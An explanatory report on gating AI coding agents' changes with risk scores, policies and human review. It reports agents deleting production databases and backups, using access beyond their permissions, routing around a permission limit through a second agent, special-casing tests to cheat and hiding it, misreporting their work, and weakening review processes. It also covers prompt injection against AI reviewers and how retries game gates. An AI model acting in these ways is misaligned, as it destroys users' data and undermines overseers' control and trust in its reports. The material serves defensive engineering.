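Knowing what kind of task a change performs does not replace these answers. Barrak and colleagues used a language model to sort infrastructure pull requests by task, then suggested which kinds of task teams might delegate to agents. They put edits to the settings of existing resources in the "delegate" group because maintainers merged agents' edits about as often as human ones and few showed signs of risk. Yet the encryption edit is a change of this kind. The model flagged 7.5% of agents' pull requests for such edits as possibly destroying a resource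 that holds data, compared with about a quarter for migrations and removals. The researchers' cutoff for recommending closer review was 15%, which they chose after seeing the results and describe as exploratory.

The figures for destruction are tentative because the researchers checked the model on a sample with only three such cases, and because the model read the diffs, not the plans. The labels for widened permissions passed the study's accuracy test, and 24.1% of the agent pull requests that added resources to existing infrastructure widened someone's access.

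Pull requests that mix application code with infrastructure need the same checks. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) found that agents' mixed pull requests took 3.24 times as long to merge, which suggests that maintainers find them harder to judge. A gate that classifies a pull request by its main content could miss one dangerous line of Terraform among 300 lines of harmless page layout. The gate should apply the infrastructure rules whenever any file could alter the plan.

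### Predicting defects in infrastructure code

Researchers have reported high accuracy for defect prediction in infrastructure code, but mostly for identifying defective scripts rather than scoring individual changes. *Source Code Properties of Defective Infrastructure as Code Scripts* (2018) used properties such as a script's length and its hard-coded values to predict which of 2,439 scripts were defective, with precision of 0.70 to 0.78 and recall of 0.54 to 0.67.

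Dalla Palma, Di Nucci and colleagues (2020), in *Within-project Defect Prediction of Infrastructure-as-Code Using Product and Process Metrics*, built models for 104 open-source projects that use Ansible, a tool for configuring servers. They trained each model on a project's earlier releases to predict which files in the next release were defective. The best method had a median area under the precision-recall curve of 0.93. A perfect model would score 1, and guessing would score roughly 0.2 in a typical project from the study.

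These models find defective files rather than dangerous changes, and a typo that stops a script from running counts as a defect just as much as a mistake that deletes customer data. The median fell to 0.31 when the models used only features of how a file had changed and who had changed it, which are the closest to those in just-in-time scores. The 0.93 may also be too high, because files that stayed defective and unchanged through several releases had already appeared in the training data. *Fine-Grained Just-In-Time Defect Prediction at the Block Level in Infrastructure-as-Code (IaC)* (2024) narrows the prediction to individual blocks of Terraform code, which leaves less for a person to check after a warning.

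Two banks have predicted which IT changes cause incidents, which is closer to what a gate needs. Their data mix infrastructure, configuration and software changes. *Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) covers 175,000 changes from one year at ING, about 2.4% of which caused a high-priority incident. ING's existing score, based on business rules, barely beat guessing, with an AUC of 0.55. The machine-learning models reached 0.60 to 0.71. At best, 5% of the changes they flagged caused incidents, about twice the average rate.

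The paper's headline figure, a "weighted recall" of up to 0.93, looks far better, but by the formula given it is the share of all changes that the model classified correctly. A model that never flagged anything would score about 0.98, or roughly 0.9 if the paper's extra weight for serious incidents applies. Kapel and colleagues recommend using the scores to rank changes for attention, and the scores are accurate enough for that. People at ING still approve every change.

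*SENTRY* (Arulpragasam, Henrysson and colleagues, 2026) describes a risk score built at the Royal Bank of Canada from several of the features in the table above, including how many systems depend on an application and how critical it is. The score also adds points for each similar past change that caused an incident, and more points if the incident was serious. The score caught 22 of 35 changes that had caused major incidents (63%), while the bank's questionnaire, which staff fill in about their own changes, catches about 20%.

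Just over half of the changes that SENTRY flagged had caused major incidents, but such changes made up 17% of the test set and are far rarer in practice. The bank recorded about 183 such changes in five and a half years, or 33 a year. If it handled 200,000 changes a year, then at the test's false alarm rate of 11%, the score would flag about 21,000 changes to catch 21 of the 33 and rate the other 12 low-risk. The real number of false alarms may be smaller, because some of the changes counted as harmless in the test had caused minor incidents and probably looked riskier than most. But the paper describes a time filter only for the text search, so other features, such as recent incident counts, may include the incident that the change itself caused. That would make the score look better than it is.

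### How agents perform on live systems

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on running systems. It gave 18 combinations of agent and model full control of machines and three attempts at each of 12 tasks, such as recovering a hung database node. The best combination, Claude Code with Fable 5, completed 28 of its 36 attempts perfectly.

Overall, the agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked after the repair, but only 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, for instance through a restart. They passed 38.9% of the checks on cleaning up, though only two tasks had such checks. An automated health check straight after a change would mostly measure whether the system works at that moment, so it would miss many of the failures.

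Gao and colleagues also used a language model to look for dangerous actions in the agents' logs. It flagged 27 of 16,511 commands. Most were attempts to find the grading scripts, but agents also deleted live data from a database replica and wiped a node to force it back into its cluster. Agents in 13 of the 18 combinations opened a damaged database at least once before saving the log needed to recover it, which can destroy the log. A risk score for pull requests would detect none of this, because the agents ran commands directly instead of submitting code changes.

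*SWE-InfraBench* (2026) tests an earlier step. It has models edit AWS infrastructure code and checks the results with automated tests. Good results there wouldn't show that an agent is safe with a live system, just as the encryption edit being valid code doesn't show that it is safe.

### Three companies' outages

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the developer alexeyondata describes losing a course platform in February 2026. The developer had moved to a new computer without copying the Terraform state, so the plan listed many resources to create. The developer noticed this, stopped the run partway and asked Claude Code to delete the duplicates. The agent then unpacked an archive containing the old state, which described the production system, and said it would run `terraform destroy` because this would be cleaner. The developer thought that sounded logical. The command deleted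 the database, the network, the servers and all the visible backups. AWS found a hidden copy and restored it 24 hours later.

The second outage affected AWS itself in December 2025, and accounts differ on the cause. According to Reuters, the Financial Times reported a 13-hour interruption after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper had four sources, according to The Decoder. Amazon blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It calls the event extremely limited, affecting one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro requests authorization by default. In both accounts, an engineer or agent had enough access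 to break a live service without a second person's approval. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

The third company, Cloudflare, carries traffic for many websites. Cloudflare (2025) reports that its network had significant failures for about two hours and ten minutes on 18 November 2025, and that on 5 December it failed to serve 28% of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes. Plushcap's summary of Cloudflare's plan attributes the November incident to an automatic update to a system that detects bots, and the December incident to a configuration change meant to protect customers from a software vulnerability. Cloudflare released new software gradually and monitored its health, but didn't put configuration changes through the same process. None of these reports identifies an AI agent as a cause.

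| Outage | Risk score on pull requests | Fixed policy | Staged release | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course platform | No, because there was no pull request | Yes for the database, if deletion protection had been on | No, because there was only one production system | Probably, if they had read the plan |
| AWS cost tracking | Only if the change went through a pull request | Yes, if it had limited the role's permissions | Not within the region, and no other region was affected | Probably, which is the remedy AWS chose |
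| Cloudflare, November | Unlikely for an automatic update | Only if someone had foreseen this kind of faulty update | Would probably have kept it small | Unlikely, unless someone reviewed each update |
| Cloudflare, December | Perhaps, if it measured how much of the network the change would reach | Only by requiring a staged release | Would probably have kept it small | Doubtful, because the change looked like a needed security fix |

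The risk score does worst in these cases, mainly because many of the actions may never have reached it. Limits on credentials apply even when an agent bypasses the pull request. In April 2026, according to Techzine, an agent working in a test environment at the software company PocketOS used an access token with wider rights than intended and deleted the production database and its backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. A token that worked only in the test environment would have prevented the deletion.

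The course platform case also shows that human review depends on what the reviewer sees. The developer caught the first mistake by looking at a list of planned actions, but missed the second after reading only the agent's explanation. The developer now reads every plan and runs the commands personally, keeps backups outside Terraform, and automatically restores one each night to check that it works. Deletion protection is also on, although anyone with enough access, including an agent, can switch it off.

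Staged release is the best protection against configuration mistakes that show up quickly, but it takes work to apply everywhere. Cloudflare (2026) describes another outage, which happened on 20 February during the company's programme to make configuration changes safer. The change that caused it was meant to automate the removal of customers' blocks of internet addresses, which staff had done by hand. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced on 1 May that the programme was complete.

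### Fixed policies and probabilistic scores

A fixed policy can check a plan in a few lines of code. For example, it can require a person's approval if the actions include "delete" and the resource holds data. The same plan always gets the same result, and each result can be traced to a rule. Because the policy needs no training data, it also works for disasters that have never happened at the company.

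Such rules needn't send every change to a human reviewer. Barrak and colleagues estimate that 8.5% of human infrastructure pull requests might destroy data and 9.8% widen permissions. For agent changes submitted under developers' accounts, the figures are 4.5% and 14.2%. Even if no pull request did both, a policy covering both risks would hold back only about 18% of the human changes and 19% of the agent ones, though the doubts about the destruction labels also apply to these totals.

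Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, tested a broader set of rules. The tool, tfdrift, detects drift, meaning differences between a company's declared infrastructure and what is actually running. It assigns each difference one of four risk levels based on the resource type and setting. Across more than 150 AWS workspaces, filtering by level removed 73% of alerts and kept 94% of the security-relevant changes. If 100 of 1,000 alerts mattered, the filter would discard 730, including six that mattered. That may be tolerable in a list of alerts, but a gate that approved those 730 changes would let six security-relevant ones through without review. A company can reduce such misses by having a person review changes to any resource type its rules don't cover.

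Scores are more useful where the danger depends on a combination of facts, such as a longer timeout on a service that 40 others call. No single rule would catch that without also stopping many harmless edits. The policy should run first, and the score should be able to add a review but not cancel one that the policy requires. Given the accuracy at the two banks, a low score doesn't justify waiving approval of an infrastructure change.

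Rules also have a weakness, because a change can satisfy their wording but miss their purpose. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) tested whether three older language models could repair security faults that Checkov, a rule-based scanner, had found in Terraform files. With the main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 83.3% of 96 repairs removed the warning, but Terraform could produce a valid plan for only 39.6%. Part of that drop came from the test setup, which couldn't load everything that some of the real-world files needed.

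Alsaid and colleagues then examined the real-world repairs whose plans they could compare with the originals. For the main model, 71.4% of these repairs (apparently ten of 14) removed the warning but left the vulnerability in place, and the rate was at least 57.1% for the other models. In nine cases, the repair rearranged an access policy so that the rule no longer matched, although the policy still granted access to every resource. Both the scanner and the planning step passed these files. A gate should therefore compare the access that people and programs would actually have before and after the change. If a repair clears a warning without reducing that access, the gate should send it to a human reviewer.

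## Protecting the score from the agents it grades

A risk score can fail the way the scanner did when Terraform repairs cleared its warning but left the dangerous access in place. The score relies on features of a change, such as its length or a missing test plan, that have tended to accompany failures in the past. If authors adjust those features to get a lower score, the score drops but the failures continue. People often call this Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

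Suppose half of a company's past changes came with a detailed test plan. Of those, 1% failed, compared with 3% of the rest, because developers who wrote a plan had usually run the tests in it. The company then tells its agents to write a detailed plan for every change. A score based on the old pattern now gives every change a 1% risk of failure, but the average failure rate is still 2%.

Cheating by a model can prevent even specialists from measuring its abilities reliably. METR, an organization that tests AI models, tried to estimate how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, measured in human working time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. METR considered none of these values reliable.

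### Feedback, training and hostile text

A score can lose its meaning for three reasons, and each needs a different defence.

An agent may adapt to feedback without intending to deceive. If the gate returns the checkout change because its description lacks detail, the agent writes a fuller description and the change passes even though the code is the same. Engineers can also cause this adaptation by keeping the prompts whose changes get approved and dropping the others. Meta avoids some of it by judging runbooks on incidents and reverts as well as on rejections. The main defence is to limit how much an agent can gain from trying again.

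An agent may also have learned in training to satisfy checks instead of doing the task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) explains that developers reward models for proxies of what they want, such as code that passes tests instead of code that works. Training then reinforces shortcuts that earn the reward, a problem researchers call reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured it in 13 models and found rates from 0% to 13.9%, which varied sharply with how developers had trained the models after their initial training. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, so inspecting the training data may not rule out such habits. The defence against this is to use checks that the agent can't see or edit.

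According to *Why do models task game*, it is unclear how much of this behaviour reflects deceptive intent and how much comes from a habit that happens to mislead. A company doesn't need to know which, because a change that passes its tests without working does the same damage either way.

The remaining danger is hostile text from a third party. An outside contributor's code comment, or a bug report that an agent has quoted in its description, may contain words meant to influence a language model. The agent may pass them on while doing its job faithfully. Such text can affect an AI reviewer, but not a regression that uses only numbers, such as Kamei's. The defence is to restrict what the scorer reads and what it can do.

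### Who controls each input

| Input | Who controls it | How the gate should use it |
|---|---|---|
| Title, description and test plan | The author | To look for mismatches with the code, but never to lower the score |
| Division of the work into pull requests | The author | Score related changes together |
| Tests that the change adds or edits | The author | Treat them as part of the change, and run the old tests too |
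| The edited code | The author, though it has to do the job | As the main evidence |
| File history and past incidents | Earlier authors and the company's incident records | To raise or lower the score |
| Services the change affects | The company's map of its systems | To raise or lower the score |
| Existing tests, run on the company's own server | The owners of the tests | To raise or lower the score |

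File history belongs to the author only in the long run, when agents have written most of it.

A gate can easily let an author's words raise a score but not lower it. It scores each change twice, with and without the description, and uses the higher result. A description that mentions payments can then send a change to human review, but one that calls the change a harmless refactor cannot lower its score.

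Language models respond to such framing. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which Shahriar and colleagues added the author's identity, a description of the task or an earlier verdict to code that models were checking for security flaws. All eight models were susceptible. They concluded that the additions mainly changed how readily a model flagged code, and had less effect on its ability to tell vulnerable code from safe code. In a gate, this amounts to an unintended change in the threshold. *Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that withholding unverifiable comments from a model protects it better than telling it to distrust them, although one test of 100 samples found that misleading comments had no significant effect on frontier models.

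### How often descriptions misstate the code

Agents usually describe their code changes accurately. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that their descriptions were generally consistent with the edits, and *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents' pull request summaries matched their commits almost as well as people's did (0.86 against 0.88 on a similarity scale). Agents' messages for individual commits matched slightly better than people's.

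*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) found clear mismatches between message and code in 1.7% of 23,247 agent pull requests, ranging from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. On a hand-labelled sample, the paper's automatic measure caught only 55% of the mismatches, and 26% of its warnings were wrong. If the same error rates held for the whole set, the true share would be about 2.4% (1.7 × 0.74 ÷ 0.55, before rounding).

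Gong and colleagues then classified 432 partial or clear mismatches by hand. In 45.4%, the description claimed changes that the agent hadn't made, and in 22.0% it left out significant ones. For a gate, an omission is worse if it hides risky code, while a false claim matters most when it concerns something reassuring, such as a new test.

Reviewers accepted 28.3% of the clearly mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others. This gap is weak evidence that people notice mismatches, because over half of the mismatched pull requests came from Copilot, and only 3.4% of those were accepted. Many of them may have been unfinished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty edits and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Reviewers accepted most of the mismatched pull requests from the other agents, about 62%, compared with about 82% of those agents' other pull requests.

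These pull requests date from 2025, and honesty seems to vary widely between models. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's reading of Anthropic's documentation, puts the rate of dishonest summaries of failing coding sessions at 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for Claude Fable 5. A company that lets descriptions lower its scores would need to recheck how honest they are whenever it changes models.

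### When smaller changes are safer

Intercom requires authors to split large pull requests because its review agent won't approve them. Splitting lowers risk when each part works by itself and some time passes between releases. If the first of six parts breaks something, engineers see the failure before the other five are live, and they have 100 lines to search instead of 600. Human and AI reviewers are also more likely to understand each part.

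Splitting a change into smaller ones lowers the score but not the risk when the parts depend on each other and merge within the same hour. Suppose a gate sends any change with a predicted risk above 2% to a person. A 600-line change scores 6%, so somebody reads it. If an agent splits it into six parts, each part scores about 1%, and all six merge unread. The chance that at least one part fails is 1 − 0.99⁶, or 5.9%, which is almost the same as the original 6%.

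The true risk can even rise, because some faults appear only when changes are combined. One pull request might add a general retry function that nothing uses yet, and another might make the checkout page call it. Neither looks dangerous alone, but together they cause the double charge. Intercom's agent that follows a change through the rest of the program might catch this when the second pull request is submitted, but a score based on size wouldn't.

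Intercom publishes no comparison of split changes with whole ones. A company can make that comparison by counting failures per completed task before and after it introduces a size limit. Failures per pull request would fall even if splitting prevented no failures, because the same failures would be spread over more pull requests.

The remedy is for the gate to group pull requests that belong to one task, or that touch connected code within a few days, and score their combined edits as a single change. In the example, the combined edits would again score about 6% and go to a person. Adding up the separate scores is a simpler approximation, but it misses faults that arise only when the edits interact. Grouping will also send some unrelated edits for review because they touch the same busy files. The gate can reduce this by grouping mainly by task, as long as the company's own system records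 each agent's task and the agent can't choose the label.

The company can distort the measure too. Intercom mentions a goal of having AI approve more than 50% of pull requests, but says it is not optimizing for that metric and wanted to remove a bottleneck that pushed engineers towards rubber-stamping. That may well be true, but the quickest way for a team to reach such a target is to loosen the approval criteria. A target for the share of changes approved should come with a fixed limit on failures among them.

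### What repeated attempts do to a gate

Suppose a faulty change has a 10% chance of passing the gate each time an agent submits it. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes is:

1 − (1 − 0.1)ᵏ

If a gate stops 90% of faulty changes on a single attempt and agents can try five times, 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of faulty changes will eventually get through, assuming the attempts are independent. To keep that share at 10%, the gate would have to let through only 2.1% of faulty changes per attempt.

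Attempts are never fully independent. If a tenth of faulty changes always pass and the rest never do, five attempts let through no more faulty changes than one. But language models can give different verdicts on the same text, and agents usually revise a change before resubmitting it, so retrying will get more faulty changes past most gates, though fewer than if attempts were independent.

The number of attempts a change takes to pass is also evidence of whether it is faulty. Suppose 20 of 10,000 changes are faulty, the gate passes 90% of sound changes and 10% of faulty ones on each attempt, and agents resubmit whatever fails.

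| Attempt | Sound changes approved | Faulty changes approved | Chance that an approved change is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,982 | 2.0 | 0.02% |
| 2 | 898 | 1.8 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 90 | 1.6 | 1.8% |
| 4 | 9 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 59% |

A change that passes on its fifth attempt is more likely to be faulty than sound, even though the gate approves it like any other. If the gate sends any change that fails twice to a person, it still approves 99% of the sound changes and lets through about four faulty ones instead of about eight.

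Real figures will be less extreme. Some sound changes fail every time because they touch sensitive code, and some resubmitted changes have been repaired. A company can allow for repairs by keeping each finding attached to the task. If an AI reviewer reports a permission error, the next version shouldn't merge without review until a separate check confirms that the error is gone or a person dismisses the finding. Meta does something similar when it excludes human-written diffs that a reviewer has rejected.

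The count of attempts has to cover every pull request for the same task, since an agent may close one and open another. It should include versions the agent tested privately against the gate, because choosing the best of five drafts by score is the same as making five attempts. For that reason, a gate should give agents specific findings they can act on and show the numerical score only to people.

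### Passing tests without doing the task

Agents have had more practice at passing tests than at satisfying any other check. The cleanest way to see whether they pass honestly is to set tasks that no honest solution can pass. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) did this by altering the tests in established coding benchmarks to contradict the written task. Five leading models of 2025 cheated on these altered benchmarks at rates from 39% to 76%.

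Newer models do better on a similar test, though unevenly. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, used part of the same benchmark in November.

| Model | Impossible tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 180 (21.7%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 180 (2.8%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 120 (1.7%) |

The study collected 55 cheats, including nine from runs with a notice that the model's work would be monitored. In every one, the agent wrote a special case into the program to fit the faulty test. In 16, it did so before running any tests, and a long series of failures didn't make cheating more likely. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that the agents read the test and wrote code to fit it, and didn't cheat just because they had failed repeatedly.

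Sonnet and Opus never mentioned the special case unprompted (0 of 52). When Ghosh asked for a final report, the agents disclosed it in all 55 cases. A gate could therefore prompt every agent to report what the user should know about the change, with almost no extra work, but the answers aren't reliable. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model it checked sometimes attempted to cheat in cybersecurity tests, and that models didn't consistently admit this when asked. AISI uses "cheating" without implying an intent to deceive.

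Warnings against cheating can also help. On 60 impossible tasks, one added sentence cut Sonnet's cheats from 22 to between one and eight, depending on the wording, and didn't reduce its honest passes. The most effective wording told the model not to write special cases for tests. The effect was much weaker in older models. In METR's 2025 figures, which Rogero reproduces, "Please do not reward hack" lowered the rate of reward hacking only from 80% to 70%. A company should test its own wording on the agents it uses.

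Impossible tasks are rare in ordinary work. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 solvable tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features as real users would. Nearly all agents passed almost all of the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. The gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. More rounds of work didn't reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it, which is another reason to count attempts.

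An agent may fail a hidden test simply by making a mistake, so Zhao and colleagues go too far in treating the whole gap as reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026) states that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't, by itself, evidence of reward hacking. Some cases were clearly reward hacking, though. One agent's "compiler" was 2,900 lines of code that looked up memorized answers to the tests. In either case, passing the visible tests is weaker evidence for a gate than it seems. The smallest SpecBench program has about 1,500 lines, so the gap may be narrower for a typical pull request.

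*EvilGenie* (2025) found reward hacking far more common on problems with ambiguous descriptions, though it had only nine of them. Better models may not solve reward hacking. *EvilGenie* found no significant trend over time, and Rogero calls the evidence mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often.

A company can apply the same method by keeping some tests where agents can't read or edit them and running them on its own server before approval. It should replace these tests periodically, because agents can learn a little about their contents from every reported failure. Session records need the same protection. In Ghosh's study, fixed rules caught 27 of the 55 cheats, while a language model that read the full session record caught all 55 and wrongly flagged five of 202 honest runs. Ghosh concludes that such a record provides evidence for a judge but can't replace the judge.

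### Whether agents have gamed a deployed gate

A search found no documented cases of an agent gaming a deployed risk gate. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because companies have published little about their gates and a successful case would look like any other low-risk change.

The closest evidence describes agents weakening or bypassing checks other than risk scores. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research group Transluce, used a language model to judge real coding sessions. In a public collection, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening a review or monitoring process without permission, and 1.8% contained a severe misstatement of success. Almost half of the cases of weakened review came from one user, so the typical rate may be lower. Transluce says agents mostly acted from overeagerness, after deciding that a change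 was too small to need the full process. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports workarounds of safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored internal completions, again to finish the user's task.

Both findings suggest that an agent is more likely to bypass a gate than to study its score. The agent should therefore have no access to the gate's prompt, rules or settings, and should not be able to merge code without passing the gate.

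### How Vercel protects its classifier

Vercel treats its classifier as a target for attack, because it reads text that users control and approves changes on the result. The company describes several defences:

- The model has no tools, so it can't run code, open files or contact other services.
- It can return only two risk levels, which lead to an approval or a warning comment.
- If the model fails or returns invalid output, the pull request goes to a person.
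- Untrusted authors, such as first-time contributors, get an assessment but never automatic approval.
- The software strips invisible characters from the input, and three tests with hostile text must all pass before each new version goes live.

Vercel calls the fallback to human review "fail-open", but security engineers would normally call it failing closed, since nothing merges by default.

The first two defences limit what a misled classifier can do to other systems, but they don't stop it from wrongly approving a change, which is what an attacker would want. Vercel acknowledges that classification is probabilistic and cites research in which attackers got past 12 published defences at least 71% of the time. It describes the worst case of a successful attack as "one low-risk PR getting auto-approved". That is too optimistic, because a successful attack could get a high-risk pull request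 labelled LOW. Two rules that the model can't override limit the damage by sending changes to protected paths and changes to 100 or more files to a person, but the model still decides whether any other change needs review.

The rule about untrusted authors also has a gap, because an agent working from a trusted developer's account counts as trusted even when it has just read a stranger's bug report. The gate could close this gap, at least where the outside text appears in the pull request, by recording which outside text an agent used and sending changes based on it to a human reviewer.

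Vercel also makes the model quote the code before choosing a label, so that it bases its decision on the edits rather than the title. This is sensible, but the model chooses LOW if it finds no evidence of risk. An overlooked danger therefore leads to approval, even though a software failure leads to human review. Human review should be the default for code outside a list of known safe categories.

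The "Incorrect?" link on every assessment can also skew the score, though less obviously. Engineers have a reason to click it when a HIGH label makes them wait for a review, but few have a reason to dispute a LOW label that lets them merge at once. Vercel checks each complaint before adding the change to its tests, but even if every correction is right, the company will hear mostly about changes rated too high. It can balance these reports by having someone regularly check a random sample of LOW labels.

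### Weaknesses that human reviewers share

Human reviewers are open to most of the same influences. They merged pull requests whose descriptions didn't match the code, which suggests that a confident description can mislead them. Their trust depends on who wrote the code, and an author whose change is refused can ask a more lenient colleague. People also face social pressure that a classifier doesn't. WorkOS describes an AISI evaluation in which an AI agent pressed a maintainer to merge a harmful change, though the maintainer refused.

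Human reviewers have some protection against repeated attempts because they remember earlier versions and get suspicious when one returns. An automated gate doesn't keep track of earlier attempts unless someone builds that in. Reviewers can also ask the author a question that nobody prepared for. But an agent can keep resubmitting, and a person who has to read every version will get tired.

Invisible characters in a code change can influence the classifier but not a human reviewer, who won't notice them. Adding a human reviewer therefore doesn't protect the classifier from hidden text.

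The largest difference from human review is uniformity. Reviewers have different habits, so a change that gets past one may not get past another. A company usually runs one classifier on every change, so a weakness in it affects all of them, and an AI reviewer may miss the same flaws as the agent that wrote the code. But uniformity also makes the damage easier to trace. If the company stores the exact input and classifier version behind each approval, it can correct a weakness and then rescore every change the old version approved. It could not do this with human reviewers.

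## Deciding where people stay in the process

If a gate approves 600 of every 1,000 changes, people still have to review the other 400. The company has to decide how to use the time they save by not reviewing the 600. The main options are below.

| Job for people | When they act | What it is good for | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review of the riskiest changes | Before the merge | Faults that a revert can't undo | The score ranks a dangerous change as safe |
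| Deferred review | Days after the merge | Poor design, sharing knowledge, reversible faults | The queue grows and nobody reads it |
| Random audits | Every month | Measuring how often the gate is wrong | The sample is too small, or the auditors miss faults |
| Ownership of the rules | Whenever somebody wants to change the gate | Preventing gradual loosening | The company judges the owner on speed |
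| Authority to stop the gate | After a bad result | Limiting repeated failures | Reviewers can't handle the work that comes back |

Deferred review is the easiest of these to neglect, because the change already works and its author has moved on. Adams and colleagues report that each organization at Meta chooses whether to allow it. A company that allows it should set a deadline, such as five working days, and stop deferring a team's reviews once too many are overdue.

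### Meta's trial of an extra reviewer

*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, describes a randomized trial of expert review for risky changes at Meta. The trial covered 15,794 diffs that Meta's risk score, DRS, placed among the riskiest 5%. Over five weeks, the researchers randomly assigned about half to a new workflow that added a recommended reviewer to each diff. An author who tried to land the diff without approval from that person or another highly recommended reviewer saw a warning, but could dismiss it by giving a reason.

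| Outcome | Change compared with ordinary review |
|---|---|
| Diffs whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold | +9.56% |
| Diffs that authors abandoned | +13.09% |
| Comments | +6.18% |
| Versions of each diff | +4.89% |
| Time reviewers spent actively reading | +0.97% |
| Time from publishing a diff to landing it | +0.45% |

These are relative changes. For example, if 20% of diffs ended below the threshold under ordinary review, about 22% would under the new workflow. The paper's abstract describes the 0.45% as extra reviewing time, but that figure also includes waiting, testing and rewriting. Active reading time better measures the reviewers' effort, and it rose so little that the extra reviewer usually can't have added a second full reading.

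The first outcome in the table is the risk score, not incidents. A score below the threshold cleared the warning, so authors in the new workflow had a reason to lower their scores that other authors lacked. Some probably removed real dangers, but others may have moved part of the change into another diff. Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that the drop in score is "a model output" and may not mean fewer production incidents.

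The paper does not report the trial's effect on incidents, although the trial was large enough to detect a big one. In Meta's 2023 test data, the riskiest 5% of diffs caused about one incident per 113 diffs. At that rate, the 7,981 diffs under ordinary review would have caused about 70 incidents, and the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of around 40%. A company that copies this workflow should count incidents from the start.

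Engineers complained that the recommended reviewers often lacked the right knowledge. Meta had built its recommender to find people likely to respond quickly, so the team built another that favoured people who knew the author's work and the files involved. In a second trial, on 5,372 diffs, reviewers recommended by the new system commented 9.94% more and accepted 7.77% more diffs than those recommended by the old one. But the total number of comments and the share of diffs ending below the threshold showed no statistically significant change.

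### How many approved changes to audit

An audit of automatically approved changes measures how often the gate lets through something it shouldn't. Suppose a company wants to know each month whether at least 1% of these changes contain a serious fault, such as the double charge in the checkout example. As in the calculation for Vercel's trial, the chance that *n* random changes contain no such fault is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the true rate. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, that has to be 5% or less:

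*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.01) = 298.1, so 299 changes

This assumes that the auditors recognize every serious fault they read. If they recognize only half, the sample has to be twice as large.

| Rate of serious faults to detect | Sample if auditors recognize all of them | Sample if they recognize half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

At the earlier price of $40 a review, 299 audits cost about $12,000 a month, or 3% of the cost of reviewing 10,000 changes. A company whose gate approves only 400 changes a month would have to read about 210 of them, which would use up more than half of the saving. It could instead spread the 299 audits over a quarter, but a gate that got worse in January might then go unnoticed until March.

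A single serious fault shouldn't shut the gate down automatically. If the true rate of serious faults is 0.1%, a monthly sample of 299 changes will still contain at least one about 26% of the time. After the first fault, the company should take a larger sample and check whether the gate approved other changes of the same kind.

Auditors find faults sooner when they sample more heavily from riskier changes. Suppose the gate approved 10,000 changes, and auditors read 150 from the riskiest 1,000 and 150 from the other 9,000. They find nine serious faults in the first group and one in the second. The raw rate is 10 out of 300, or 3.3%, but this overstates the overall fault rate because half of the sample came from a tenth of the changes. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 60 faults in each, or 1.2% of all approved changes. The second group still needs a decent sample because some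 dangerous changes may have low risk scores.

### What Anthropic's engineers still read

Clinton writes that Anthropic tiers its code by risk and decides for each tier how much review to automate, with some entire codebases under strict human approval. The system logs the reasons for every automated approval, and people read a risk-weighted sample. A new AI reviewer starts in a form of shadow mode, where a person must approve its comments, and the security team tests it by trying to insert malicious changes. Clinton doesn't give the size of the sample or say how many bad approvals people have found in it, so other companies can't judge how well the design works.

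One incident shows why the company also limits what agents can do. An agent that investigates alerts had no permission to deploy fixes, so after a model upgrade it asked a second agent, which could write code, to push one. A human review step caught the attempt. Clinton concludes that limits should restrict what an agent can access and do, including its access to other agents, rather than rely on its instructions.

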